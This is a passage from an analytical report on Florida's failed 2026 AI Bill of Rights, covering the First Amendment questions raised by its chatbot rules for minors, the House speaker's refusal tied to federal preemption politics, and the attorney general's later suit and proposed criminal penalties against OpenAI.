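2. Does it depend on the content of speech? A law does if it applies because of a topic or message, or if the state adopted it out of disagreement with a message.
3. Does it survive the right level of scrutiny? A content-based law faces strict scrutiny, so the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny. It must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

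Branch concluded that the social media law burdened speech because it restricted who could speak and read on certain platforms. But it was probably content-neutral, since it targeted features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay, regardless of what the posts were about. It also looked narrow enough to survive intermediate scrutiny. It did not restrict 16- and 17-year-olds, it covered only platforms where at least a tenth of the daily users under 16 averaged two hours or more a day, and children could still browse without an account.

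Walker had thought Florida should educate parents about the controls they already had. Branch replied that the state could reasonably decide this would work less well, because parents were not using those controls. Judge Rosenbaum dissented, calling the law "plainly unconstitutional on its face".

On October 14, 2026, months after the AI bill had died, a panel of the appeals court overturned the injunction 3–0, according to the Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026). The judges again found the law probably content-neutral and no broader than needed to protect minors from social media addiction. MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) quotes their remark that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected", which suggests they saw no political slant in the law. The ruling concerns only which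 side is likely to win. The case now returns to the federal court in Tallahassee, and NetChoice said it was considering its options.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

A state defending chatbot rules could argue that the First Amendment does not apply because chatbot output is not speech. It would cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. In May 2025 Judge Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it with video games and other protected media, but she thought they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expression. She did allow the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights. The case settled before an appeals court could consider either point.

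The state could also cite an August 2026 ruling on California's law against addictive feeds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that the judge treated a minor's personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not as speech. A companion chatbot also mirrors its user, but the analogy is imperfect because a chatbot writes new sentences instead of arranging existing posts.

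Companies would reply by citing *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games are protected speech, even though players' choices help determine what happens on screen. A chatbot's developers also shape its characters, although they do not write each line as a game's scriptwriter might.

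Florida would probably have lost at this step regardless of whether a court treated the chatbot's words as speech, because the child's own messages are speech. The state had already tried the most obvious way around this problem in the social media case, where the attorney general argued that the law merely stopped platforms from making contracts with children. Branch rejected this argument because the law singled out places where people express themselves. Florida could have made the same argument for the AI bill's clause on contracts with minors, but a court would very likely have rejected it too.

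### The consent rule

The consent rule was the most vulnerable of the three main rules for children because it lacked much of what had saved the social media law.

First, the bill was harder to call content-neutral. Florida Senate records show that the passed text defined a companion chatbot partly by its "emotion-based questions". The state would have argued that such questions are a technique for holding a child's attention, like infinite scrolling. A company would have answered that a question about feelings differs from one about homework only in its subject.

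The exclusions were worse for the state, because a video-game character could lose its exclusion by discussing mental health or self-harm, and a smart speaker could lose its own by producing output likely to stir the user's emotions. Branch had noted that the social media law had no exemptions based on a platform's content.

If a court had found the rule content-based, it would probably have struck it down under *Brown*. In that case, California argued that its ban helped parents, but the Supreme Court thought that the industry's age ratings already provided most of that help and that closing the modest remaining gap was not a compelling interest. Chatbot companies could have pointed to their own parental controls. Florida could have replied that a chatbot, unlike a game, can remember a child's secrets and bring them up the next day, and that the harm in Setzer's case was graver than anything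 California had proved. But Florida would have needed strong evidence about chatbots in general, and the surveys and small studies available in early 2026 did not provide it.

*Brown* also distinguished between enforcing a parent's decision and requiring a parent's permission in advance. A state may have the power to do the first, but that does not mean it can stop children from hearing or saying anything until a parent agrees. In February, Florida Senate staff warned senators about this distinction, quoting a federal judge in Ohio who had relied on it in ruling against that state's social media law. The warning lost some of its force in June 2026, when the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, sided with the state. In *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis criticised that ruling as the product of a moral panic.

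Even under intermediate scrutiny, Florida would have had to defend a broader rule than the one in its social media law. The AI bill covered everyone under 18 and every platform with a companion chatbot, however little time children spent there. This made it more like a Mississippi law that requires parental consent for all minors on social media. Branch had contrasted the Mississippi law with Florida's narrower social media law. Justice Kavanaugh, writing alone in 2025, said the Mississippi law was probably unconstitutional, although he agreed that it could take effect for the time being. The AI bill was easier to defend in one respect, because it had no flat ban for younger children.

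Courts outside Florida were divided in 2026. In June, Judge John Gerrard blocked the age checks and parental consent rule in a Nebraska social media law, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). But on October 15, a day after the Florida decision, the Eleventh Circuit lifted an injunction against Georgia's age-check law for social media, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*. The Eleventh Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts in Florida. Branch had listed Georgia's law among those that trial judges had found content-based, so the Eleventh Circuit may now tolerate broader laws than her order suggested. A chatbot consent rule without the topic-based exclusions would have a reasonable chance of being upheld there.

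The bill gave parents their powers only if they had consented, so whether those powers survived in court would have depended on the consent rule. Some might have survived had they been separate from it. Gerrard left in place Nebraska's requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a minor's posts and messages. This suggests that the power to read a child's conversations, the most intrusive in the Florida bill, may be easier to defend in court than the requirement to get a parent's consent.

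In February 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for social media users under 16, according to Kalau (2026). Florida's bill would have left the number of hours to the parent, which fits better than a limit chosen by the state with the principle in *Brown* that a state may support a parent's decision.

### Age checks for adults

To ask parents for consent reliably, a platform must know which users are children, and that requires checking adults' ages too. Martinez expected the AI bill to lead to such checks, and judges had read the social media law the same way. Florida Senate staff list no method for checking age among that law's rules for social media accounts, but Branch treated age verification as one of its requirements and accepted that this burdened adults' speech.

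Older precedents favour the companies. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sending indecent material to minors online, partly because websites could not effectively exclude children without also excluding adults. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), it kept a narrower federal law on hold. The Court reasoned that parents could install filters at home, so adults would not have to identify themselves.

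*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) made age-verification laws easier to defend. The Court upheld a Texas law that requires commercial pornography sites to verify their users' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny, described the burden on adults as modest, and accepted checks based on government identification or transaction records. Justice O'Connor had suggested in a separate opinion in *Reno* that better technology might one day make age checks constitutional.

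The main dispute is how far *Paxton* reaches. Texas was keeping children from sexual material that they have no constitutional right to see, so checking adults' ages was incidental to a lawful restriction. Most conversations with a companion chatbot are about ordinary subjects that a 15-year-old has a right to discuss, so on a narrow reading *Paxton* gives little support to a chatbot age check. Branch read it more broadly and applied its reasoning to social media. The dissent objected that the law would chill adults' speech. Masnick and Gellis recall Techdirt's warning that the ruling was unlikely to stay confined to pornography.

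Age checks would have posed a further difficulty for Florida because people tell chatbots private things. An adult who must show a driving licence before confiding in a chatbot about a failing marriage has more reason to hold back than one who must show it before posting holiday photographs. Leek could have reduced this problem by requiring platforms to offer the "anonymous" check from Florida's law on sexual websites, which leaves no identifying details on file, but the bill let platforms choose how to check ages. Asking only for a birth date would have burdened adults very little but kept out very few children.

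### The hourly notice

The notices raise a different problem because they would have made companies deliver the state's message. Martinez named compelled speech as an unresolved issue for the bill. Courts are generally more tolerant of required messages that state plain facts about a product. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising, a state can require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

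"This chatbot is not human" fits that description well because it is true, undisputed and only one line long. A company might argue that repeating it every hour is excessive when nearly everyone already knows it, or cite the researchers who fear that reminders could harm lonely users. Those arguments might defeat the hourly repetition, but probably not a single notice at the start.

The instruction to take a break is harder to defend because it is advice. It implies that long conversations are bad for the child, which the company may not believe. A similar dispute concerns Minnesota's social media law, which requires mental health warnings at login. Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group* reports NetChoice's argument that the law turns companies into "mouthpieces" for the state. A reminder to take a break is milder than a health warning, but a ruling against Minnesota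 would give chatbot companies a useful precedent.

Leek's general notice for bots contained no such advice, so it was easier to defend than the notice for children. But it also applied to automated social media accounts that had no means of showing the notice, and a court could well find the duty unduly burdensome for them.

### The duty to block sexual material

The duty to keep companion chatbots from sending children sexual material had the strongest legal footing. It restricted speech based on content, which normally means strict scrutiny. But the Supreme Court has long allowed states to keep minors from sexual material that is obscene by the standards for their age, and the bill borrowed a definition designed to stay within that category. The Court confirmed in *Paxton* that a state can enforce such a restriction even if it somewhat burdens adults. The duty also applied only to minors'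 accounts and required "reasonable measures," not a perfect filter.

A recent decision on AI-generated images suggests judges will take the state's interest seriously. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes sexualised images of people, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The judge thought the balance of hardships weighed heavily in the state's favour. The parallel is limited because Minnesota's ban protects the people in the pictures, whereas Florida's rule would have protected the child who received the material.

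The Florida rule went further by also requiring platforms to take reasonable measures against chatbots "encouraging" a child to engage in conduct depicted in harmful material, which a chatbot can do without writing anything explicit. If a 17-year-old asked whether she was ready to have sex with her boyfriend and the chatbot replied that the decision was hers, the attorney general might have called this encouragement, even though the reply would not have met the definition of harmful material. A court could have addressed the problem by reading "encouraging" narrowly, to cover urging a child into sexual acts but not answering a question about them.

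## Why the House refused the bill in March and April 2026

Perez argued that AI was a subject for the federal government, an objection that would have applied to almost any state bill on AI. He did not base his refusal on free speech or on the bill's drafting.

### Perez's argument

Before the session began, Perez set aside December 8–12 for House committees to study AI's effects on Florida's industries, according to Route Fifty's *‘AI Week’ crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025). That Monday, Trump announced that he would sign an order against state AI rules. By February, Perez was telling reporters that the federal government had "first dibs" on the issue. The Daily Signal (2026), a conservative news site, also quotes him as having "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech".

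His case, as he made it between February and April, had four steps:

1. AI is a matter of national security and bigger than any one state, so it needs one national set of rules.
2. The president has said that the federal government should set those rules.
3. Fifty different state laws would frustrate that plan.
4. Florida should therefore leave AI to the federal government.

The third step has some force, because a small company with a companion app would find it expensive to follow different definitions, age limits and deadlines in every state. But this is an argument for a national law, and Congress had not passed one, so Florida was choosing between its own chatbot rules and none.

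In a television interview on April 19, Perez said that neither the president's order nor proposed federal legislation contained a mandate for states to "take the initiative and have 50 different proposals on artificial intelligence", WLRN reported. But a state does not need a federal mandate. It can pass laws to protect children or consumers unless federal law or the Constitution prevents it.

House leaders left open the possibility of acting on AI later. The Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom* quotes Perez as hoping that the federal government would "take the lead" and adding that otherwise "the state's got to do what we have to do". WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026) attributes the first part of that remark to Sam Garrison, who was in line to be the next speaker. In either case, the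 remark suggests that the House was waiting for Congress, so any judgment of the refusal depends largely on how likely Congress was to act.

### What the president's order could do

Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14365*, signed on December 11, complained that state AI laws create a patchwork that is especially hard on start-ups, push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and sometimes regulate beyond a state's borders. He gave federal officials five main instructions:

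- **Litigation.** The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- **Review.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that the task force should challenge.
- **Funding.** States with laws on that list were to lose access to part of the remaining money in a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
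- **Agency proceedings.** The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- **Legislation.** Two White House advisers were to draft a recommendation to Congress for a national law that would displace conflicting state laws.

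None of this displaced a state law by itself. Federal law can preempt (override) state law only through the Constitution, an act of Congress, a treaty, or a regulation that Congress authorized an agency to make. An order telling federal officials what to do is none of these. If Florida had enacted the AI bill, companies would have had to obey it from July 1 unless a court blocked it. WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026) therefore overstated the order's effect by describing it as "preempting most AI state restrictions".

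The threat to funding was more immediate, because an agency can attach conditions to some grants without winning a lawsuit against the state. Trump told agencies to consider requiring that states either not enact a conflicting AI law or agree not to enforce one while they received the money. Florida could have lost grant money by passing the bill, which would have been a practical reason for caution, but Perez spoke about national security and the president's wishes instead.

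It was also unclear whether the administration would have singled out Florida. The Commerce Department's list was due by March 11, two days before Florida's regular session ended, and was to cover existing laws, not pending bills. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) described California's and New York's safety laws for the most advanced AI models as the likely first targets, and noted that Trump had named only Colorado's AI law.

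### How the federal plans treated child safety

Perez's argument is weakest on child safety. Trump instructed his advisers not to propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on child safety, data centers, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The companion chatbot rules were child safety rules, so on a plain reading they fell in an area the president intended to leave to the states.

That exception applied only to the recommendation for Congress, so the task force could still have sued over a child safety law and the Commerce Department could still have listed one. Stanford CIS (2025), a center for internet law at Stanford University, doubted that the government could challenge every state AI law. Dozens of states had laws on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse alone.

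The recommendation, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out on March 20, a week after SB 482 died. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but to let states enforce "generally applicable" laws that protect children. This exception looks narrower than the one in the order. It would clearly cover a general ban on child sexual abuse material, but might not cover a consent rule written only for chatbots.

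The wording is open to dispute. Another passage would preserve laws of general applicability, "including particular laws to protect children", and Florida could have argued that its chatbot rules were among those particular laws. A company would have replied that a law about one kind of AI product is not generally applicable. According to The Daily Signal, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already used the narrower wording when he promised that preemption would spare state child protection laws.

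| Part of Florida's bill | Trump's instructions for a national law, December 2025 | White House framework, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot rules for minors | Leave to the states | Unclear, because the rules were specific to AI |
| State and local AI contracts | Leave to the states | Leave to the states |
| AI in public schools | Probably leave to the states, as a state's own use of AI | Leave to the states |
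| Notices on bots | No exception | No clear exception |
| Sale and disclosure of personal data | No exception | No clear exception |
| AI-generated likenesses | No exception | Congress should consider a federal rule |

The administration also wanted Congress to adopt several of Florida's ideas, including tools that let parents manage a child's screen time and account, and age checks that could rely on a parent's word. It went further than Florida on self-harm by asking for features that reduce the risk, while the Florida bill only offered an alert to parents. But it warned Congress against ambiguous content standards and "open-ended liability". The Florida bill was open to that criticism because it set a $50,000 penalty per violation without defining a violation.

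Perez could have followed the order closely and still let the House vote on the chatbot rules for minors, the school rules and the contract ban, dropping only the notices for adults and the data rule. The legislature did something similar for data centers. In the regular session it approved a measure that in part requires companies building very large ones to pay for their own electricity and water, WGCU reported. Trump's order lists both data centers and child safety as exceptions, so it cannot explain why the House acted on one and refused to consider the other.

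Perez could have replied that water and electricity are local, while a chatbot company serves the whole country. That distinction is reasonable, but it does not come from the order.

It was also uncertain whether Congress would pass a national AI law. It had failed at least twice to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released a draft bill on March 18 that differed from the White House framework on copyright and developers' liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). In *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, thought child safety might move faster than preemption but saw no guarantee that Congress would pass anything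 soon in an election year.

Perez nevertheless told reporters on April 28 that he expected Congress to address AI "soon". Anna Eskamani, a Democratic representative from Orlando, disagreed, saying, "The federal government is not going to move on it." She blamed the influence of technology companies and the White House. The evidence available that spring supported her view more than his.

### What the Trump administration did

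The administration's actions supported Perez better than its documents did. In February the White House wrote to Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, that it was "categorically opposed" to his AI bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill would have made the largest AI developers publish plans for safety and child protection. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the letter an unusual intervention in state matters because it gave no legal rationale. The bill died, and a supporter, Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, blamed the White House's "mid-session attack memo".

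By early March, Axios was reporting that the White House wanted states to hold off on regulating AI in almost all cases until Congress passed a federal framework. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about the pressure on Utah and other states. A speaker who wanted to stay on good terms with the president could reasonably have concluded that the exception for child safety would not protect him.

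But the White House may have seen Florida's bill differently from Fiefia's bill in Utah. Fiefia's bill regulated how developers manage the risks of their most advanced models, and the administration was especially keen to stop states from regulating AI development. The Florida bill mainly regulated how companies offer finished products to children and other customers.

Reports of direct contact with Florida officials are more relevant, but they rest on unnamed sources. The Daily Signal reported in February that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. NBC News' *Super PAC backed by AI titans pledges $5 million* cites one source who said that Sacks and Taylor Budowich, a former Trump official turned outside adviser, had told unnamed "state officials" of their opposition. WLRN's explainer later presented the approach to Perez as fact.

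A White House official told The Daily Signal that the administration supported AI regulation that protects minors and that "any reporting otherwise is fatally flawed". In that statement, the official disputed that the White House opposed protecting children but did not deny that anyone had called the speaker. Perez's spokeswoman, Amelia Angleton, said he believed states should not interfere with Trump's ability to lead on the issue.

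Even if the contact took place, it may not have changed Perez's mind. A source close to House leadership told The Daily Signal that he had opposed the bill before he heard from the White House, though that source had an interest in making the speaker look independent. House leaders had also sent Rizo's bill to four committees in mid-January, a long route for a 60-day session, which suggests they were in no hurry to pass it. The pressure probably made it easier for Perez to keep opposing the bill, but nobody has shown that it caused his opposition.

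Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that favours state AI laws, argued that the White House was trying to keep down the standard that a national law would have to meet. He reasoned that serious protections in Republican states would raise it. This fits the Utah letter, but it is a critic's inference about the administration's motives.

### The feud with DeSantis

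Perez and DeSantis had been fighting since Perez became speaker. WLRN's report on the special session said the House had given the governor nearly anything he wanted for most of the previous six years, but Perez insisted on its independence. Term limits required DeSantis to leave office in January 2027, and the Miami Herald wrote that the House's refusals showed how little leverage he had left.

The feud is well documented, but whether it caused the refusal can only be inferred, and the evidence is mixed. On April 28 Perez rejected both topics DeSantis had added to the special session, AI and vaccines, which is consistent with wanting to embarrass the governor. But he gave a separate reason for each. He was "uncomfortable" with unvaccinated children in schools, an objection unrelated to federal power. He also agreed to take up DeSantis's new congressional map, so he was not blocking everything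 the governor wanted.

The feud may explain how the House refused the bill better than why it did. A speaker on good terms with the governor might have allowed a hearing, asked for a narrower bill or negotiated over the rules for children. Perez did not need to do any of this and had little reason to do DeSantis a favour.

### The $5 million for Byron Donalds

WLRN also pointed to political money, reporting that Byron Donalds, the US representative favoured to succeed DeSantis, had received "a $5 million donation last month" from Leading the Future, a leading pro-AI super PAC. Super PACs are committees that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections. Leading the Future's major funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

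Leading the Future told NBC News in February that it would spend about $5 million to help Donalds' campaign, partly on a longer-term effort to promote the benefits of AI. On March 4, it gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee supporting him. The Senate passed SB 482 the same day, though nothing connects the two events. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) found the same $3 million in the group's first-quarter filings.

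American Mission Florida then put $2 million into advertisements for Donalds, according to WUSF's *Sarasota's property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026). The group's chairman was Bill Furst, Sarasota County's property appraiser, and its listed address was a Staples store in Tallahassee. As of April, its only funding was the $3 million from Leading the Future.

The pledge is good evidence that the AI industry wanted influence in Florida, but it does little to explain why the House refused the bill. Donalds served in Congress and had no vote in the Florida Legislature. The House had also left the bill unheard since January, before NBC News reported the pledge. Florida Republicans may have taken the money as a warning against opposing the industry, but that is speculation.

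Later spending makes it even harder to see the pledge as payment for one side's policy. In mid-July, Public First Action, a group backed by Anthropic and others who favour AI safety rules, also began spending to support Donalds. Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026) reports that the group's advertisement praised him for "standing with Florida and against Washington" on protecting children from AI. His campaign denied that either group's money could influence him.

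### From the first refusal to the special session

The House's position was visible before the Senate voted. ClickOrlando's *‘Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights’ frozen in Florida House* (2026) reported on February 20 that no House committee had heard the bill with three weeks left in the session, and that Perez would not say whether it would advance. On March 4, the day of the Senate's vote, Perez told reporters that the White House's position and the House's had "both been pretty clear publicly".

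DeSantis kept pushing for AI rules, and on March 6 he appeared at the Capitol with Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychology researcher. The couple co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the risks of AI. Tegmark said AI companies should face rules similar to those for a restaurant in Tallahassee, which cannot sell a sandwich until an inspector has checked its kitchen. DeSantis said there had to be "a way to pull the plug", according to WLRN's *DeSantis heightens push for AI rules as bill falters* (2026).

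SB 482 died in the House on March 13. So did SB 7030, a linked bill that would have kept some records of the attorney general's investigations confidential.

On April 15, DeSantis added AI to the special session's agenda, along with public-records exemptions related to investigations of AI harms, so supporters could bring back both bills. He still had no sign that the House would take up either.

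At a press conference in Jacksonville on April 22, DeSantis warned House Republicans that voters would ask them, "Why are you siding with big tech against the people of this state?" Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026) reports that he also brought up a shooting at Florida State University. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot may have interacted with the suspected gunman. The bill had little bearing on such a case, because it did not restrict what a chatbot could write about violence.

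### SB 2-D and SB 4-D

Brodeur filed SB 2-D on April 24. Albritton had promised an identical bill, and Brodeur told senators it was "the same one we voted for last month". The official records support them. The bill's long title, which lists its provisions, matches that of SB 482 as passed in March. Both bills affect the same thirteen sections of Florida law and have an effective date of July 1, according to the Florida Senate.

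Refiling the same text let the Senate move quickly, since members had already debated it. But it also kept every drafting problem in the March version, including the undefined term "personal information" and the uncertain meaning of a violation. A shorter bill confined to children would have tested whether Perez would honour the president's exception for child safety, whereas the refiled text let him repeat his earlier answer. Companies would also have had less time to prepare, with about nine weeks between the Senate's second vote and July 1, compared with seventeen after the first.

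SB 4-D, also by Brodeur, would have exempted from Florida's public-records law information that the attorney general's office held about suspected violations of the chatbot, bot and data rules. The office could have disclosed this information for certain purposes during an investigation, and some of it would have stayed confidential afterwards. The exemption depended on sections of law that the main bill, SB 2-D, would have created, so it was useless without that bill.

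### April 28 and 29

DeSantis made a last appeal about an hour before the session opened on April 28, sharing a 30-second video that called AI billionaires "the new digital Epsteins", after the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The video presented the lawmakers' vote as a choice between the public and "the digital Epsteins". Grall, who thought the bill was too weak, called it "despicable" to portray the bill's opponents as Epstein sympathisers, according to WGCU.

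Within minutes of opening the session, Perez told House members that nobody in the House had filed a bill on AI or vaccines before it began. "Consequently, we will not be taking up those issues," he said. The House would vote on the congressional map the next day, and then members could go home.

This was accurate but a weak reason, because the House received SB 2-D that same day and could have taken it up. Perez was also partly responsible for the lack of a House bill, since Rizo's bill had gone unheard and members had no reason to expect anything different in April. Perez later repeated his argument about the federal government to reporters.

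The Senate already knew the House's position when it met at noon, and it finished at 12:25. Senators unanimously agreed to take SB 2-D from the Rules Committee, which had planned to hear it that afternoon, and then waived the rule requiring readings on separate days. The bill passed 37–1, with Grall opposed. Gaetz, who had opposed it in March, voted for it this time, according to the Florida Senate.

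SB 4-D passed 33–4. It needed two-thirds of those voting because Florida's constitution requires that for new exemptions from the public-records law. Senators Gaetz, Grall, Berman and Garcia voted against it.

DeSantis wrote on social media that voters had elected Republicans to protect them from "the Big Tech cartel and the medical industrial complex", yet "not a single Republican House member could even be bothered to file a bill". He dismissed the episode as "political shenanigans" (Costeines, 2026). In another post, he said he looked forward to seeing House members campaign as "Big Tech enthusiasts".

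The charge is politically effective but does not rebut Perez's argument. Many technology companies did want federal rules in place of state ones, and Perez's decision suited them, but that does not show that he acted on their behalf. The case for a national standard has to be judged on its merits. Perez also acknowledged that DeSantis was "not wrong" to want to protect children.

Perez also had defenders outside the legislature. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Courage* (2026) praised him for stopping a bill it considered "troublingly broad and vague". Parts of the bill deserved that criticism, particularly the data rule, but the House could have amended the bill if it found the text too vague. The committee that received SB 2-D never discussed it, and the bill died there on April 29, two days before the last date in DeSantis's call.

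### WLRN's forecast

WLRN's doubts about the bill proved correct when the House refused it. Caputo wrote that Perez "isn't so sure" about the bill's chances, which was, if anything, too cautious, because Perez had ruled the bill out in March and controlled what the House considered.

Her explanation for the doubt was less exact, because she grouped Perez's opposition with Trump's order, the White House's approach and the money for Donalds as "stiff opposition" to the bill. Trump could threaten Florida's funding and Leading the Future could buy advertisements, but only Perez, as speaker, could keep the bill off the House floor.

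## Florida after the bill's defeat, May to December 2026

The House's refusal left Florida without new chatbot rules, but Attorney General James Uthmeier, whose office would have enforced the bill, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under existing law. He then proposed criminal penalties harsher than anything in Leek's bill. In November the House got a new speaker, who talks about AI very differently from Perez.

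### The cases against OpenAI

Uthmeier opened his criminal investigation into OpenAI a week before the special session. On April 21 the Florida Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) that prosecutors had reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the alleged gunman in the April 17, 2025, shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured several others. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

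OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available in public sources and had not encouraged illegal or harmful activity, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. The company also described ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool with hundreds of millions of legitimate users.

Uthmeier's comparison leaves out intent. A librarian who tells a stranger when the campus is busiest has not committed murder just because the stranger turns out to be a killer, but may have if the librarian knew the plan and helped with it. The case therefore depends partly on what Ikner had told ChatGPT by the time it answered him. Prosecutors would also have to connect the answers to OpenAI itself, which is harder because a company's guilt normally depends on what its people did and knew.

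On June 1, about a month after the bill's second defeat, Uthmeier filed a civil suit against five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, describes the suit as the first of its kind by a state. Uthmeier wants damages and an end to the practices he calls deceptive and dangerous.

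The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) combines several legal theories:

- **Deceptive and unfair practices.** The state's lawyers allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers, while it knew of serious dangers. They rely on the same consumer protection act that Leek had used for his bill.
- **Public nuisance.** This is an old type of claim against conduct that harms the community as a whole. If the state wins, a court can order the defendant to end the harm.
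- **Altman's personal liability.** The lawyers allege that he personally chose which features went into ChatGPT and disregarded the risk to human life.

The deception theory avoids some of the constitutional problems the bill would have faced. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so the state can challenge OpenAI's marketing without settling whether a chatbot's output is speech. But the state must show that the marketing was likely to mislead people, and some of its evidence is only loosely relevant. For example, it cites a study in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about world events. That figure covers several companies' products and has little to do with whether ChatGPT is safe for a teenager.

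The allegations about children are closer to the bill's provisions. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of Florida users under 13 and collects minors' data without meaningful parental oversight. They also object that its memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and switched on by default, lets it simulate a "personal" connection.

The bill defined a companion chatbot by three features: memory, a sustained personal dialogue and unprompted emotional questions. If the bill had passed, the department could have tried to prove the third and then punished OpenAI for giving minors access without consent. It would have had to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, but not that it deceived anyone. However, the bill would not have taken effect until July 1, so a suit filed in June had to rely on existing law.

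Existing law has a gap for the most serious alleged harms. The consumer protection act normally exempts claims for personal injury or death, so OpenAI has a good argument against paying damages under it for the shooting or for suicides. The state may be able to avoid that exemption through its nuisance claim, but a judge would have to accept that a chatbot can be a public nuisance.

The lawyers disclaimed any federal claim, presumably to keep the case in a Florida court. The suit is also less exposed to preemption than the bill was, because it relies on an old, general statute. The White House had proposed in its March framework to let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws that protect children, and a ban on deceptive practices fits that description better than a consent rule written for chatbots.

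By September, the criminal investigation appears to have led to no charges, and the civil suit to no judgment. WUWF (2026), a public radio station in Pensacola, reported that the investigation was still under way then. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* describes the civil suit's filing and allegations but mentions no ruling.

### The proposal for criminal penalties

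On September 8, at a press conference in Tampa, Uthmeier proposed a law to punish companies whose AI products take part in crimes. The state's police commissioner, Mark Glass, stood with him. FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) lists the harms that Uthmeier raised: violent crime, child sexual abuse material, scams and potentially harmful medical advice.

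WUWF reported that, under the proposal, a company could be liable for a crime in which its AI product took part, whether it owned, controlled or merely distributed the product. That includes companies with "practical control" over how the product is designed, trained, deployed or made safe. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) lists fines, restitution to victims and court-ordered monitoring as possible penalties. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* adds that a company could be suspended in Florida, which might hurt a large chatbot company more than a fine.

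Uthmeier's office did not release the full text, so it is unclear what a company would have to know or intend. In Tampa he talked about state of mind, but in connection with his investigation of corporate executives, asking "What intentionality was there?" and "How aware were they" of the crimes. He acknowledged that the state "can't lock up a company behind bars", according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

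The mental state required for guilt, which the proposal leaves unspecified, matters more than any other part of it. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write emails that trick pensioners out of their savings. If the law required intent to help him, prosecutors would almost never convict the company. If it required knowledge, they could convict the company if its staff saw the emails and left his account open. If it required recklessness, they could convict the company if it released the chatbot knowing that its filters usually missed such requests. If it required no particular mental state, the company would be guilty even if the man had found a way around the best safeguards available.

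Covering distributors would widen the law further. A small Tampa software firm might license the same model for an office product, with no control over how the developer trained it. On the broadest reading of the proposal, the firm would be liable if the man used its product for his emails.

| | AI Bill of Rights | Suit against OpenAI | September proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of law | New civil rules | Existing civil law | New criminal law |
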